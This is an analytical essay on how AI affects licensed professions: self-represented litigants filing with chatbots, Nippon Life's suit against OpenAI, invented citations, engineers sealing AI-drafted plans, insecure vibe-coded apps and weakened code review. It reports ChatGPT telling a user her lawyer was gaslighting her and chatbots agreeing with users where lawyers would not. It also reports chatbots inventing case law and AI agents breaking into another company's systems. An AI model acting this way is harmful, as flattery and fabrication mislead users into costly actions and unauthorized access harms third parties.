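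Debt is a weak explanation for this rise. People who fall behind on their debts usually get sued, which would mean more self-represented defendants. Shah and Levy found fewer of them, 3,896 in fiscal 2025 compared with an average of 4,650 from 2015 to 2022, while self-represented plaintiffs nearly doubled. The retreat of federal agencies is a better explanation, since it would leave more people to sue for themselves, but it began in 2025 and the rise was already steep in 2024. AI probably caused a large part of the increase, though nobody has shown how large.

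### How much of the writing is AI's?

Kalish writes that two recent studies found AI-flagged writing in over 18 percent of self-represented filings. Neither study quite found that.

Shah and Levy took 200 random federal complaints (the document that opens a lawsuit) from each year between 2019 and 2026 and ran them through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, then 1 percent in 2023, 3.5 percent in 2024, 10.5 percent in 2025 and 18 percent in early 2026. The sample included complaints drafted by lawyers, and the public archive it came from has too few from self-represented people. If self-represented people use AI more than lawyers do, their share is higher than 18 percent. With only 200 complaints per year, the margin of error puts the 18 percent figure between about 13 and 24 percent.

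In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) studied 12,842 complaints, all filed by self-represented people, in civil rights cases and cases under various other federal statutes. He scored each complaint on three traits of AI prose: sentences of similar length, words that chatbots overuse, and a varied vocabulary. Some people wrote like this before ChatGPT existed, so he subtracted the share of older complaints that scored as high. This gave an estimated rate of AI use since ChatGPT's release of 13.9 percent for complaints people wrote freely and 4.3 percent for those on the courts' standard forms, which leave less room for a chatbot's prose. These figures average three years of fast growth, so they understate recent use. With a looser or stricter cutoff, the 13.9 percent becomes 15.4 or 10.3 percent.

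According to a Georgetown Law essay, AI detectors are unreliable. The benchmark that Shah and Levy rely on included no legal text, detectors have wrongly flagged people who write English as a second language, and in one study rewording AI text cut detection from 70.3 percent to 4.6 percent. The detector wrongly flagged only one of 800 older complaints, which answers the concern about legal text fairly well. It is weaker evidence about second-language writers, because lawyers wrote most of those complaints. If people reword AI text to the point that detectors miss it, the true share of complaints containing it would be higher than measured. Detectors also can't identify people who asked a chatbot whether to sue and then wrote the complaint themselves, and that advice may matter more than help with the writing.

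### Who gains from suing with a chatbot

Zhang and colleagues describe the decision as a choice among hiring a lawyer, going alone and dropping the matter. Suppose a lawyer costs $10,000 and wins 60 percent of the time, while people on their own win 20 percent of the time and put in work they value at $3,000. A chatbot cuts that work to $500 and leaves the chance of winning unchanged. These numbers are invented, but they show who is affected. The table gives the average gain from each choice:

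| Value of the claim | With a lawyer | Alone | Alone with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | −$4,000 | −$1,000 | $1,500 |
| $20,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 | $3,500 |
| $40,000 | $14,000 | $5,000 | $7,500 |

With the chatbot, the person with the $10,000 claim sues instead of dropping it. The person with the $20,000 claim stops paying a lawyer and gains more on average, despite winning less often. The person with the $40,000 claim should still hire the lawyer. But if she believes the chatbot's confident prose and thinks she has a 40 percent chance of winning alone, she will expect to gain $15,500 that way and won't hire one. Her true average gain alone is $7,500, which is $6,500 less than she would average with the lawyer.

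Most of the new litigants seem to be people who would not otherwise have sued. Shah and Levy found that the number of cases with lawyers held steady, and Cohen-Sasson measured a fall of only 3.2 percent. Some people may still have dropped their lawyers while others hired them, which the totals would not show.

The results in court are poor. Cohen-Sasson compared finished cases with and without signs of AI writing:

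| Freely written complaints since ChatGPT | Flagged as AI | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.01 | 4.40 |
| Dismissed | 61.1 percent | 53.6 percent |
| Ended before the defendant answered | 47.8 percent | 39.0 percent |
| Plaintiff won, where a court gave judgment | 6.4 percent | 8.4 percent |

The last row compares about 3 wins in 47 judgments with 28 in 333, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The difference in dismissals is more reliable, though many recent cases are still open and weak cases tend to end first.

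Cohen-Sasson offers several explanations. Chatbots are good at citations, but federal judges look for specific facts that make a claim plausible. Easier drafting may also bring in weaker cases. In Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, he says that the labor of writing a complaint and a lawyer's warning that the case was weak used to hold such cases back. Chatbots remove that labor and tend to agree with the user where a lawyer might not. In the same article, James Tyminski, who defends businesses in Ohio, describes a plaintiff who filed five or six very long amended complaints, apparently with AI's help. The court threw out her case, but Tyminski thought that with a lawyer "she would have recovered something".

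Shah and Levy's results are less discouraging. Among self-represented cases that closed within 180 days, judges dismissed 60 percent before AI and 63 percent after. Settlements rose from about 20 to 23 percent, outright losses fell from 19 to 13 percent, and wins stayed below 1 percent. Because there were also many more cases, the number of settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to over 900. If the extra settlements were worth anything, more people got something out of their cases than before.

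### The case for letting them

Supporters of wider access compare using a chatbot with having no help. Nan Zhong, a software manager, believes that four universities rejected his son for being Asian American. He told Law360 Pulse that he had approached about 80 lawyers and legal organizations without finding one to take the case. "For people like me, who speak English as a second language", he said, AI "is a game changer". He uses it to summarize long briefs and find bad citations in the other side's papers. In August 2026 he partly defeated a motion to dismiss one of his suits.

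Georgetown Law's essay treats the issue as one of justice as well as convenience. It objects to calling self-represented people a burden on the courts when companies file debt suits in bulk and hope to win by default. In its view, people turn to chatbots because "they had no other choice". Cohen-Sasson adds that being heard has value even for people who lose, and that having a claim dismissed by a judge is different from never being able to reach one.

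I find this persuasive for small claims that no lawyer would take. It is weaker as a description of who has benefited so far.

The share of self-represented plaintiffs who got a fee waiver, which courts grant to people with little money, fell from 42.3 to 35.9 percent after ChatGPT's release. Many of the new litigants are evidently not among the poorest.

### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

Graciela Dela Torre's case shows what can happen when a chatbot contradicts a person's lawyer. Nippon Life, her employer's disability insurer, approved her claim for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow in 2019 and stopped paying in November 2021. She sued, and in January 2024 she accepted a settlement and gave up all further claims. The court dismissed the case "with prejudice", meaning she could not bring it again.

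A year later she wrote to her lawyer that the settlement rested on errors and that she wanted to reopen it. He replied that there had been no errors and reminded her of what she had signed. According to Nippon, she uploaded the correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and the reply said that he was. She fired her lawyers and used ChatGPT to write a motion to reopen the case. The judge denied the motion in February 2025.

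ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* lists 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements that she filed in the old case. She also pursued a new lawsuit, and Kalish puts the total at more than 60 filings. Nippon says the filings included an invented citation and baseless accusations against one of its lawyers. Nippon put the cost of responding at $300,000, according to Daily Journal's *ChatGPT on Trial*.

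In March 2026 Nippon sued OpenAI for that money and $10 million in punitive damages. It alleges that OpenAI induced Dela Torre to break the settlement, helped her abuse the courts, and practiced law without a license. The last claim relies on the Attorney Act, which Illinois wrote for unlicensed individuals. Nippon did not use the 1917 ban on corporations practicing law, which Kalish thinks was the obvious choice.

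The choice matters because OpenAI argued in its May 2026 motion to dismiss, reported by RTÉ, that ChatGPT "is not a person" and uses no legal knowledge or skill. That argument would help less against a law aimed at companies. OpenAI also argued that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use ChatGPT to do it, according to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer’s Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026). The company says the software cannot have the knowledge or intent that the other two claims require.

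Nippon answers that the defendant is OpenAI, which trained the product, monitors its use and is responsible for it. It also cites OpenAI's own account of AI agents that broke into another company's systems, in which OpenAI called them "hyperfocused" on a goal.

Kalish accuses OpenAI of inconsistency for praising ChatGPT as a legal aid and then calling it a mere predictor of words. The two positions are compatible, since a book of legal forms is useful even though it has no intentions. But the comparison gets weaker as the advice gets more personal, and no book would have told Dela Torre that her lawyer was misleading her. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* therefore treats the case as one of faulty product design, since the main problem was not an invented fact. OpenAI changed its terms in October 2025 to prohibit using ChatGPT for tailored legal advice. The case was still pending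 on October 9, 2026.

Neither justification for the unauthorized practice rule fits this lawsuit well, because Nippon is neither a client who got bad advice nor a law firm losing business. The rule is supposed to protect Dela Torre, who lost a lawyer willing to tell her no. A lawyer who filed the same motions would have risked fines and discipline, which is one reason lawyers refuse hopeless cases.

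### Invented citations

Chatbots sometimes make up court decisions, including names and dates. Licensed lawyers have filed these too, as in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the best-known early case, where New York lawyers submitted decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge in Massachusetts barred a California lawyer from a case over fictitious citations in three filings and ordered him to pay the other side up to $10,000. Toyo Keizai's *裁判でAIを使ったアメリカの弁護士4人に｢罰金｣処分* (2026), a Japanese version of a New York Times article, reports fines for four American lawyers and an apology from an elite Wall Street firm. One lawyer had not known that AI could invent cases.

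Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in France, keeps the best-known list of court decisions about invented material and records whether a lawyer or a self-represented person filed it. The list proves that a license does not prevent the error, but it can't be used to determine which group makes the error more often, because it omits filings that had no problem. Self-represented people are involved in only about 17 percent of federal cases, so if they and lawyers appeared equally often on a list of such decisions in federal cases, the rate per case would be about five times higher for self-represented people. Even that comparison would mix people who used AI with people who did not.

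The list also depends on who got caught and whether a judge wrote about it. A judge might fine a lawyer in a published order but ignore a bad citation from a tenant without a lawyer, which would understate the share of cases involving people without lawyers. Or a judge might check the tenant's papers more closely than the lawyer's, which would overstate it. Nobody has measured either bias.

The license makes a clearer difference after an error, because a court can fine anyone but can also report a lawyer to a board that can end the lawyer's career. In Techdirt's *Not Ready For Prime Time* (2026), the lawyer Cathy Gellis writes that lawyers remain fully accountable to their clients whatever tool they use. In October 2026, the New York State Bar Association approved guidelines on checking AI-assisted work and, separately, on AI systems that serve the public directly.

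### Who catches the errors, and who pays

In litigation, the opposing lawyer and the judge's clerks can look up the citations. An invented case is about the easiest AI error to catch because it won't be in the legal databases, so anyone who checks will probably catch it.

Judges need time to review filings, and dockets have grown. Shah and Levy counted the docket entries, such as motions, responses and orders, in the first 180 days of each case. Self-represented cases averaged 16.9 entries before AI and 23.3 in the second quarter of 2025. Because there were also more of these cases, their total entries per court rose 158 percent. Cases with lawyers also grew, from 18.2 entries to 22.5, so people without lawyers are not the only cause. Cases did not take longer to finish, but the number of judges is almost fixed, and the federal courts' interim guidance bars judges from drafting opinions with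 AI. Judge Patrick Schiltz of Minnesota wrote in one dismissal that a litigant "cannot dump hundreds of pages of documents on a court". The Decoder quotes him calling the flood of filings an "existential threat".

If a tenant without a lawyer relies on a chatbot and it invents a citation that helps her, opposing counsel will point out that the citation does not exist. But if the chatbot overlooked her best defense, or she is about to miss a deadline, the same lawyer has every reason to say nothing. Judges read self-represented people's filings generously but cannot argue their cases for them. The errors that go uncaught in court are therefore mostly the ones that hurt the person using the AI.

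Outside court, often no one checks the AI's work. Someone may write a will with a chatbot and have too few witnesses sign it, and the mistake will surface after the one person who could fix it has died. Two friends may sign a business contract that doesn't cover what happens if one of them leaves, and discover the gap years later. Someone whose chatbot wrongly advises that a claim is hopeless will never file it, so no judge or researcher will see the error. Zhang and colleagues cite an October 2026 evaluation by the testing firm Vals AI in which the best model fully completed only about a quarter of a set of complex legal tasks. An incomplete contract is harder to notice than an invented case, and it produces no court decision for a database to count.

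### Supervised openings

Some regulators have let non-lawyers or software do lawyers' work under certain conditions. Arizona licenses legal paraprofessionals, who may represent clients in certain kinds of cases without a lawyer after passing examinations and a character check. Utah has let companies and non-lawyers offer legal services in a program that requires them to report data to a regulator. Washington State pioneered the idea by licensing legal technicians, but decided in 2020 to stop licensing new ones.

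Utah's regulator has reported few complaints of harm relative to the number of services delivered. This is mildly reassuring, but many clients hire help because they cannot judge legal advice themselves, and they won't complain about a defective will if they don't know it is defective. Complaints are better at detecting rudeness, delay and overcharging. Independent lawyers could provide much stronger evidence by reviewing a sample of finished work without knowing whether a lawyer or a non-lawyer had done it.

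In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates most English law firms, authorized Garfield, a firm that uses AI to help businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court. The software may not propose case law, which removes the risk of invented precedents. The client must approve each step, and named solicitors are accountable for the result and carry insurance. These conditions restore two safeguards, a limit on the work and a person responsible for it. The narrow task also helps, because unpaid invoices are far more alike than employment disputes.

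A few months later, an English ruling raised doubts about how much work a solicitor may delegate. In *Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys* (2025), the High Court held that an employee without the right authorization may support a solicitor in running a lawsuit but may not run it, even under supervision. Many firms had relied on experienced staff to run cases under supervision. The professional body for legal executives, whose members do much of this work, took the case to the Court of Appeal. The same limit would presumably apply to supervised software, so firms like Garfield also need to know which decisions the solicitor must make personally.

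정 (2026), in *日, 변호사·세무사 업무 AI 도입 규제 완화 제도 정비 추진*, reports that Japan's government plans to revise its ban on unlicensed people doing the work of lawyers and tax accountants so that the ban does not block AI services. Ministers intended to settle the principles by the end of 2026.

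## What happens in engineering, where safety rests on a named person's seal?

An American may write a lawsuit with a chatbot and file it without a lawyer, but generally may not use a chatbot to draw up and file plans for an office building without a licensed professional. For most bridges, water systems and large buildings, state law requires a licensed engineer's seal on the plans, a stamp with the engineer's name and license number. The contractor and occupants mostly cannot check the calculations, so they rely on the engineer who sealed them.

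### What an engineer must do before sealing

Responsible charge is the rule that a licensed engineer must direct and control the work he or she seals. North Carolina's engineering board (2025) sets out the state's version in *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services*. An engineer sealing the roof design for a school gymnasium, for example, must already be competent in that kind of structure through education or experience. She must personally know the project, including how much snow the roof has to carry and whether the school wants to hang a scoreboard from it. She needs the authority to change or reject the design, both while others are working on it and at the end. She must also be able to answer questions about engineering decisions, such as why the trusses are as deep as they are.

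A technician may run the calculations and draw the trusses under the engineer's direction, so the rule has always allowed task shifting, as long as a named license holder takes part throughout.

Much engineering needs no seal. Many states exempt engineers who work on their employer's products, including most people who design cars, appliances and factory machines. Texas exempts both these engineers and the design of most private houses. Safety in exempt work depends on the company's own testing, product regulators and the threat of a lawsuit.

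### Engineer A's report and Engineer A's plans

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) has an ethics board that publishes advisory opinions about unnamed engineers. In NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, an environmental engineer called Engineer A has to write a report on a groundwater contaminant and prepare plans for changing the groundwater equipment at the same site, both for one client. The mentor who used to review Engineer A's drafts has retired, so Engineer A turns to AI tools for both jobs. The drafting software for the plans is new to the market, and Engineer A has never used it.

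Engineer A checks the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles and searching for phrases that the software might have copied. Engineer A then looks over the plans briefly and makes a few changes to suit the site. The client finds the report's introduction suspiciously polished but is otherwise fairly satisfied with the report. But the plans have misaligned dimensions and lack safety features that local regulations require.

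The ethics board held that the report had stayed under Engineer A's direction and control, because Engineer A knew the subject and had checked the draft much as one would check an intern's. It also faulted Engineer A for putting the client's private data into an open AI tool without permission and for not documenting the technical sources. The board did not object to drafting the plans with AI, but it held that Engineer A had acted unethically by sealing them without maintaining responsible charge.

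These two rulings are hard to reconcile. Under NSPE's definition of responsible charge, which O'Beirne quotes, merely reviewing finished documents is not enough. Engineer A's work on the report consisted mostly of reviewing what the AI had written, although Engineer A had supplied the data and had been observing the site for over a year. The board seems to have distinguished the two jobs by how thorough the check was, which is a looser test than its own definition.

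The board's comparison of AI with an intern is a useful guide to the engineer's duties. As with an intern, the engineer should give the AI constraints and challenge its recommendations before accepting them. But an intern who leaves out a safety valve can say whether she forgot it or thought it unnecessary, and will probably remember it next time. An AI tool can also produce an explanation, but it may have little to do with how the tool arrived at the drawing.

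The opinion contradicts itself on disclosure. Its discussion treats the AI's contribution as large enough to warrant disclosure, but its conclusion finds no duty to tell the client unless the contract requires it.

The seal did not stop the faulty plans in this case. The client noticed the problems after Engineer A had sealed and delivered the plans. Many clients hire an engineer because they lack the expertise themselves, and those clients would probably have missed the omitted safety features.

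### What the licensing boards ask for

An ethics opinion carries far less legal weight than a licensing board's decision. The US boards work together through the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which also writes the licensing examinations. Delegates from 67 of its 69 member boards attended its August 2025 annual meeting, which began with workshops on topics including AI (NCEES, *Minutes and Reference Material*, 2025). The council adopted a position statement on AI that year, according to its newsletter (NCEES, 2025).

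In January 2026 the Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent its statement, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), to every license holder in the state. The covering letter describes a noticeable national increase in the use of AI to generate plans and technical analyses, and explains that Idaho has not made the statement a law or rule.

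| | NSPE ethics opinion | North Carolina guidelines | NCEES statement, as circulated in Idaho |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Advice from a professional society | A licensing board's reading of its binding rules | Advice only |
| What the engineer must do with the AI's output | Understand and challenge it, with at least the scrutiny that human work gets | Understand it and be able to reproduce it without AI | Check it independently before using it |
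| Records | Cite technical sources | Keep data inputs, methods and validation procedures | Document methods, data sources and assumptions |
| Telling the client | Encouraged | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

All three bar or discourage engineers from using AI to work in fields they do not know. They differ most on what counts as a check. An engineer in Idaho could satisfy the NCEES statement by testing the AI's answer against a rough estimate, while one in North Carolina must be able to produce the answer another way. NCEES also recommends that each member board write its own guidelines or rules, so these differences may grow.

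Boards will also have to decide how to investigate complaints. In NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026), Chantell Cornett, a public member of Arizona's board, argues that investigators should ask whether AI was the right tool, used properly and under professional oversight, by someone who accepted full responsibility for the result, rather than whether the engineer used AI. She advises firms to start with scheduling, summaries and template work before using AI on anything an engineer will seal.

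### Can an engineer reproduce what the AI did?

North Carolina's guidelines require only that the engineer be able to reach the result without an AI program, so she may use conventional software. Engineers have long used such software to solve thousands of equations at once, which nobody could do by hand.

Many checks are quick. For a simple beam under an even load, the greatest bending moment (the turning effect the beam must resist) is the load per meter times the square of the span, divided by 8. A beam that carries 10 kilonewtons per meter over 8 meters must resist 80 kilonewton-meters. If the AI has designed it for 50, the engineer will know within a minute that something is wrong.

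Other AI results are much harder to repeat. An AI might compare 500 arrangements of the gymnasium's trusses and choose the lightest. The engineer cannot realistically repeat that search by hand, but the safety of the roof depends only on the chosen arrangement, which she can analyze in the usual way. The requirement is reasonable if it means that she must be able to show for herself that the design is safe, but it makes much less sense if she must retrace how the AI found it.

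Recalculating is seriously limited because it tests only what is on the drawing. Engineer A's plans lacked required safety features, and recalculating the other parts would not have revealed that. The engineer needs a list of what the design must contain, preferably one she wrote before seeing the AI's version. Otherwise, automation bias may lead her to miss the same things the AI did.

Whether this works at scale depends mainly on how long the work takes. Suppose a design used to take 40 hours, but with AI the drafting takes 5 hours and a proper independent check takes 15. An engineer can then finish two designs a week instead of one. If she skips the check, she can seal eight. The rule is workable for an engineer who settles for two, but clients who pay by the design will find an engineer who skips the check cheaper.

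Something similar has happened without AI. In Claims Journal's *Florida Board Drafting Rules That Could Stem Bogus Engineering Reports in Claims* (2026), the Miami engineer John Pistorino describes reports for insurance disputes written by people who had seen the property only in photographs. One engineer who testified for plaintiffs claimed to have written as many as 300 reports in a year, more than one every working day. Complaints to the Florida Board of Professional Engineers rose from one in 2021 to at least nine in 2023. According to *Questionable Engineering Reports Continue to Be a Problem in Claims Litigation* (Miles, 2026), the board considered new ethics rules in May 2026 but did not adopt them.

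A board could look for engineers who seal far more work than their colleagues, pick a few of their designs at random, and ask them to explain the main decisions. That would test whether they can meet their duty to answer questions, and it would cost much less than reproducing whole designs. North Carolina's record-keeping requirement would help with this audit, but neither the state's guidelines nor the NCEES statement provides for one.

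### When engineers lent their seals

Long before AI, some engineers put their seals on work they had not supervised. Gilbert (2026) reports a recent case in *Engineering Board Suspends Licenses After Finding Improper Use of Professional Seal*. The US Virgin Islands board suspended two engineers, Francisco Nadal and Wayne Callwood, for six months because Nadal had let Callwood use his seal on land surveys that Nadal had not prepared, supervised or reviewed. Nadal testified that he had no surveyor's license and had never visited the properties.

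The seal on the surveys was a computer image that a student had made, with Nadal's name misspelled. Callwood had embedded it in the template for all his survey drawings. He told the board that "everyone does it", which the board found unsupported. Both men must complete an eight-hour ethics course and then serve a year's probation.

A land surveyor, rather than the official records office, exposed the arrangement. Lawrence Best, who had 58 years' experience, filed a complaint in May 2023 and paid for his own lawyer. The board issued its order 32 months later, in January 2026. It also had evidence that Nadal had admitted to a board member in 2019 that he was stamping surveys for Callwood.

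Best's main concern was that the surveys were wrong, with property markers far from where they belonged. The board declined to consider this, saying it could not rule on accuracy without a court's determination. The case therefore established that the supervising engineer had not done any supervision, but not whether any landowner was worse off.

Other cases involve forgery. The Florida Board of Professional Engineers' *Final Order David Chavez* records a $5,000 fine in August 2025 for an unlicensed man who sealed documents with another person's name and license number. ENR's *Florida Board* describes a son who forged the signature of his father, an engineer who had died in 2018, hundreds of times on inspections of plumbing, electrical and mechanical systems. The investigation began only when a contractor or agency noticed irregularities in the reports. An Oklahoma board proposed two $20,000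 fines over a permit application that named another engineer beside a signature that did not match, according to a 2026 opinion of the Oklahoma Attorney General.

Outsiders exposed the Virgin Islands and Florida inspection cases because they noticed something odd in the paperwork. AI could make such abuse harder to detect. An engineer could seal AI-generated plans without reading them, and the signature would be genuine. No accomplice could reveal the abuse, as a borrower can when an engineer lends out a seal.

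### No discipline over AI yet

No engineering board appears to have disciplined anyone over AI-generated work as of early December 2026. Courts have acted much faster against lawyers. In June 2026 a federal appeals court suspended a lawyer for six months over a brief with AI-invented material and false statements about his use of AI. The Board of Immigration Appeals imposed a matching suspension in *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi* (2026).

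The lack of cases is weak evidence that engineers are using AI well. A judge receives every brief and can look up a citation in minutes, whereas a flawed beam may hold for years before anyone has a reason to check the calculation. Boards rely heavily on complaints, and the Virgin Islands case took almost three years from complaint to order.

A board may also punish careless use of AI under an existing offense, without mentioning AI. The Florida Board of Professional Engineers' *Final Order Joseph Simmons, PE* concerns structural plans for a duplex in Jacksonville that were "materially deficient". The board fined the engineer $1,000 plus costs and barred him from structural work until he passes a 16-hour examination, after which it will review his projects at six and 18 months. Nothing suggests that he used AI, but he was charged with negligence, which would also apply to an engineer who sealed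 a chatbot's mistakes. Published orders may therefore not show how common careless use of AI is.

### What else stands between a bad design and a collapse

The seal is only one of several barriers, and some of the others do not depend on the designer's judgment.

| Barrier | What it can catch | Is it independent of the designer? |
|---|---|---|
| Building code | Modest errors, through safety margins | Partly. Others write the code, but the designer applies it |
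| Plan review | Missing features that the code requires, and sometimes wrong calculations | Yes, if the reviewer works for the city. Less so if the owner chooses and pays the reviewer |
| Inspection | Construction that does not match the plans | Yes, but the inspector works from the designer's plans |
| Load test | A structure too weak for its load | Mostly. The result does not depend on the calculations, though the designer may choose the test load |

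Building codes include generous safety margins. A common American rule multiplies a floor's own weight by 1.2 and the weight of people and furniture by 1.6. If a beam carries 50 kilonewtons of floor and 40 of people and furniture, it must be strong enough for 124, although the expected load is only 90. A designer who underestimated both loads by a fifth would design for about 99, and the floor would probably stand, but the margin would not help if the designer had left out a part.

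Plan review is the check most likely to catch an omission, since the reviewer can compare the plans with the code's requirements. Its quality varies, though, and a busy reviewer may trust the seal. Inspection happens too late for many design errors, and an inspector may approve work that exactly follows a bad plan. Load tests provide the strongest evidence but are expensive, so engineers mostly reserve them for foundations, some bridges and unusual structures.

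An independent check can still fail. In 2018 a pedestrian bridge under construction at Florida International University collapsed onto a road and killed six people. Federal investigators found that the designers made calculation errors and that a second firm hired to review the design missed them.

AI could also make these checks less independent. If a designer overlooks one error in ten and a city reviewer overlooks one in five for unrelated reasons, one error in 50 gets past both. If both rely on the same AI model and it misses the same errors each time, the reviewer may overlook nearly every error that the designer overlooked.

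### Software, where most people need no license

Most software has no seal and no plan review. Regulators examine the software in aircraft and some medical devices, but anyone may publish a website that stores health records. NCEES dropped its licensing exam in software engineering in 2019 because so few people took it. NCEES president Elizabeth Beckett wrote in *Licensure Exchange* that cybersecurity and other new fields do not always fit the traditional licensing framework. She wants the profession to ask where the public is at risk, though she says this "does not mean licensing everything".

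AI has opened this field to far more people. In "vibe coding", a person describes an application in ordinary language and an AI agent writes nearly all of the code. One service, Lovable, reported more than eight million users and over 100,000 new applications a day in early 2026.

For *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) collected 9,041 open-source applications in which AI had written at least 90 percent of the code, and audited the security of 200 that were live on the internet. Two AI agents examined each application with two sets of security tools. The researchers merged duplicate reports, had another agent test whether each flaw was exploitable, and reviewed the remaining 1,287 candidates by hand, confirming 1,186 flaws.

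Ninety-one percent of the applications had at least one flaw, and about two-thirds of the flaws were of high or critical severity. Many involved broken access control, which lets people see or change data they shouldn't. One healthcare provider's platform exposed a large volume of customer information. Better instructions and AI tools designed for security reduced the number of flaws but did not eliminate them.

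The study did not establish who built the applications, and some builders were probably professionals, since many programmers use Claude Code, one of the two AI tools in the study. It also had no comparison group, and applications written by people have security flaws too. The results show that these applications were unsafe to put online, but not how much of the danger came from AI or from the builders' inexperience.

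Other evidence on AI-written code supports the same conclusion but is weaker. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) cites the security company Veracode, which found flaws in nearly half of AI-generated code. *VibeGuard* (2026) cites CodeRabbit, a seller of automated code review, which found 1.7 times as many issues in AI-generated code. Both companies profit when people worry about bad code. *VibeGuard* also cites a Georgia Tech project that had traced 74 publicly recorded vulnerabilities to AI coding tools by March 2026. That is a tiny share of all recorded vulnerabilities, but the count includes only those that researchers could trace.

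### What happened to review when output doubled

A trained programmer who reads AI-written code before release could catch many of these flaws. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies how well that check holds up at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by accepted pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before the company accepts it. The study covers 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

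The company approached its target in the tenth month. Developers submitted about 12 percent more pull requests when they first used AI, and the gain grew as they kept using it. He and colleagues estimated this by comparing each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers whose AI use had not changed. The developers chose when to start, so the size of the effect is uncertain. By the end, the company labeled about 90 percent of its pull requests as AI-authored.

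Review did not keep up. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, and within months automated review covered more of them than human review did. Human reviewers also increasingly approved changes without comment, so the human check weakened without any manager having to abolish it.

The share of changes that the company later reversed stayed flat, as did later fixes. This is encouraging and may mean the AI's code and the automated reviewers were good enough. But with twice as many changes, a constant rate means about twice as many reversals. Many security flaws also cause no visible trouble until someone exploits them, so reversals are a poor measure of the kind of flaw Deng and colleagues found.

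Public software projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured how often someone other than the author formally reviewed a change in 2,135 collections of open-source AI code. The rate held at about 80 percent for changes with no sign of AI. It was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with signs of AI, but that gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few very active contributors may account for it. Among contributors the paper classes as "fleet operators", the rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent.

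Developers are also using AI to review code. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 percent of the developers surveyed said they used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and between 13 and 23 percent let it write review comments autonomously. Interviews suggested that the growing volume of code to review was pushing people to adopt AI review, but the results do not support the idea that AI review removes that burden.

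Engineering firms that adopt AI will face the same pressure, and the lent seals show that engineers do not always supervise work even when the law requires it. But engineering differs from software in several ways. A programmer can reverse a bad change in minutes, while a contractor cannot easily replace the foundation under a finished building. Software firms can run thousands of automatic tests on every change, but engineers can rarely test a building before people use it. On the other hand, a building mostly has to withstand weather and gravity, while software has to withstand attackers who search for its weakest point.

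The lack of a license may not be the main reason reviewers approved so much without comment. The company had set a target for output and none for review, and a licensed firm could do the same. Engineers who design cars need no seal either, yet their work still undergoes crash tests and checks by regulators. A closer test would follow an engineering firm as AI doubles the number of designs it seals, and count the hours its engineers spend on each design and the errors the city's plan reviewers find. No such study seems to exist.

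## Will there still be experts able to check?

Most people who check AI's work today learned their jobs before AI could do them. Practice taught them to do a task, or to see that AI has failed at it, without AI's help. Trained people may lose this ability when they practice less, and newcomers may never gain it if AI does the tasks they would have learned on. A decline among trained people could show within months, but a shortage of skilled newcomers might go unnoticed until today's experts retire.

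### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the large bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can analyze the camera's video and mark suspicious spots. The standard measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

The best-known evidence that doctors lose skill comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). Four Polish centers introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a trial that switched it on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each center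 after the AI arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Before the centers introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent). The uncertainty range for this six-point drop is 1.6 to 10.5 points. Adjusting for patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms such as bleeding barely changed the result. Detection fell at all four centers, and only four doctors improved. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change, though there were few in either period.

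The researchers suspect that doctors who get used to the AI's marks search less carefully without them. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when the AI was on.

### Why the Polish result is uncertain

The same centers also got busier in those months. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, and the centers used the free capacity to see people from their waiting lists. They did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Doctors may have hurried because of the heavier workload, but the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took.

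The patients may have differed too. The second group included more men, who have more adenomas, so the rate should have risen. But the centers did not record why 37 percent of the patients had come, and the reason can make a large difference. In a later Norwegian study, doctors found larger polyps in 56 percent of patients having a follow-up after an earlier polyp or cancer, compared with 30 percent of those who came because of symptoms. *The Institutional Window* (Bauer, 2026), a working paper on AI and liability, reports that the Polish article now has a corrigendum that restores the reason for the colonoscopy as a factor in the analysis.

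Another doubt is that doctors using AI in the second period found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, also below the 28.4 percent they had found before without it. After adjustment, that difference could be due to chance. If it is real, either relying on the AI made the doctors worse even while it was helping them, or something else about those months made adenomas harder to find, such as a heavier workload or different patients, which could explain both drops.

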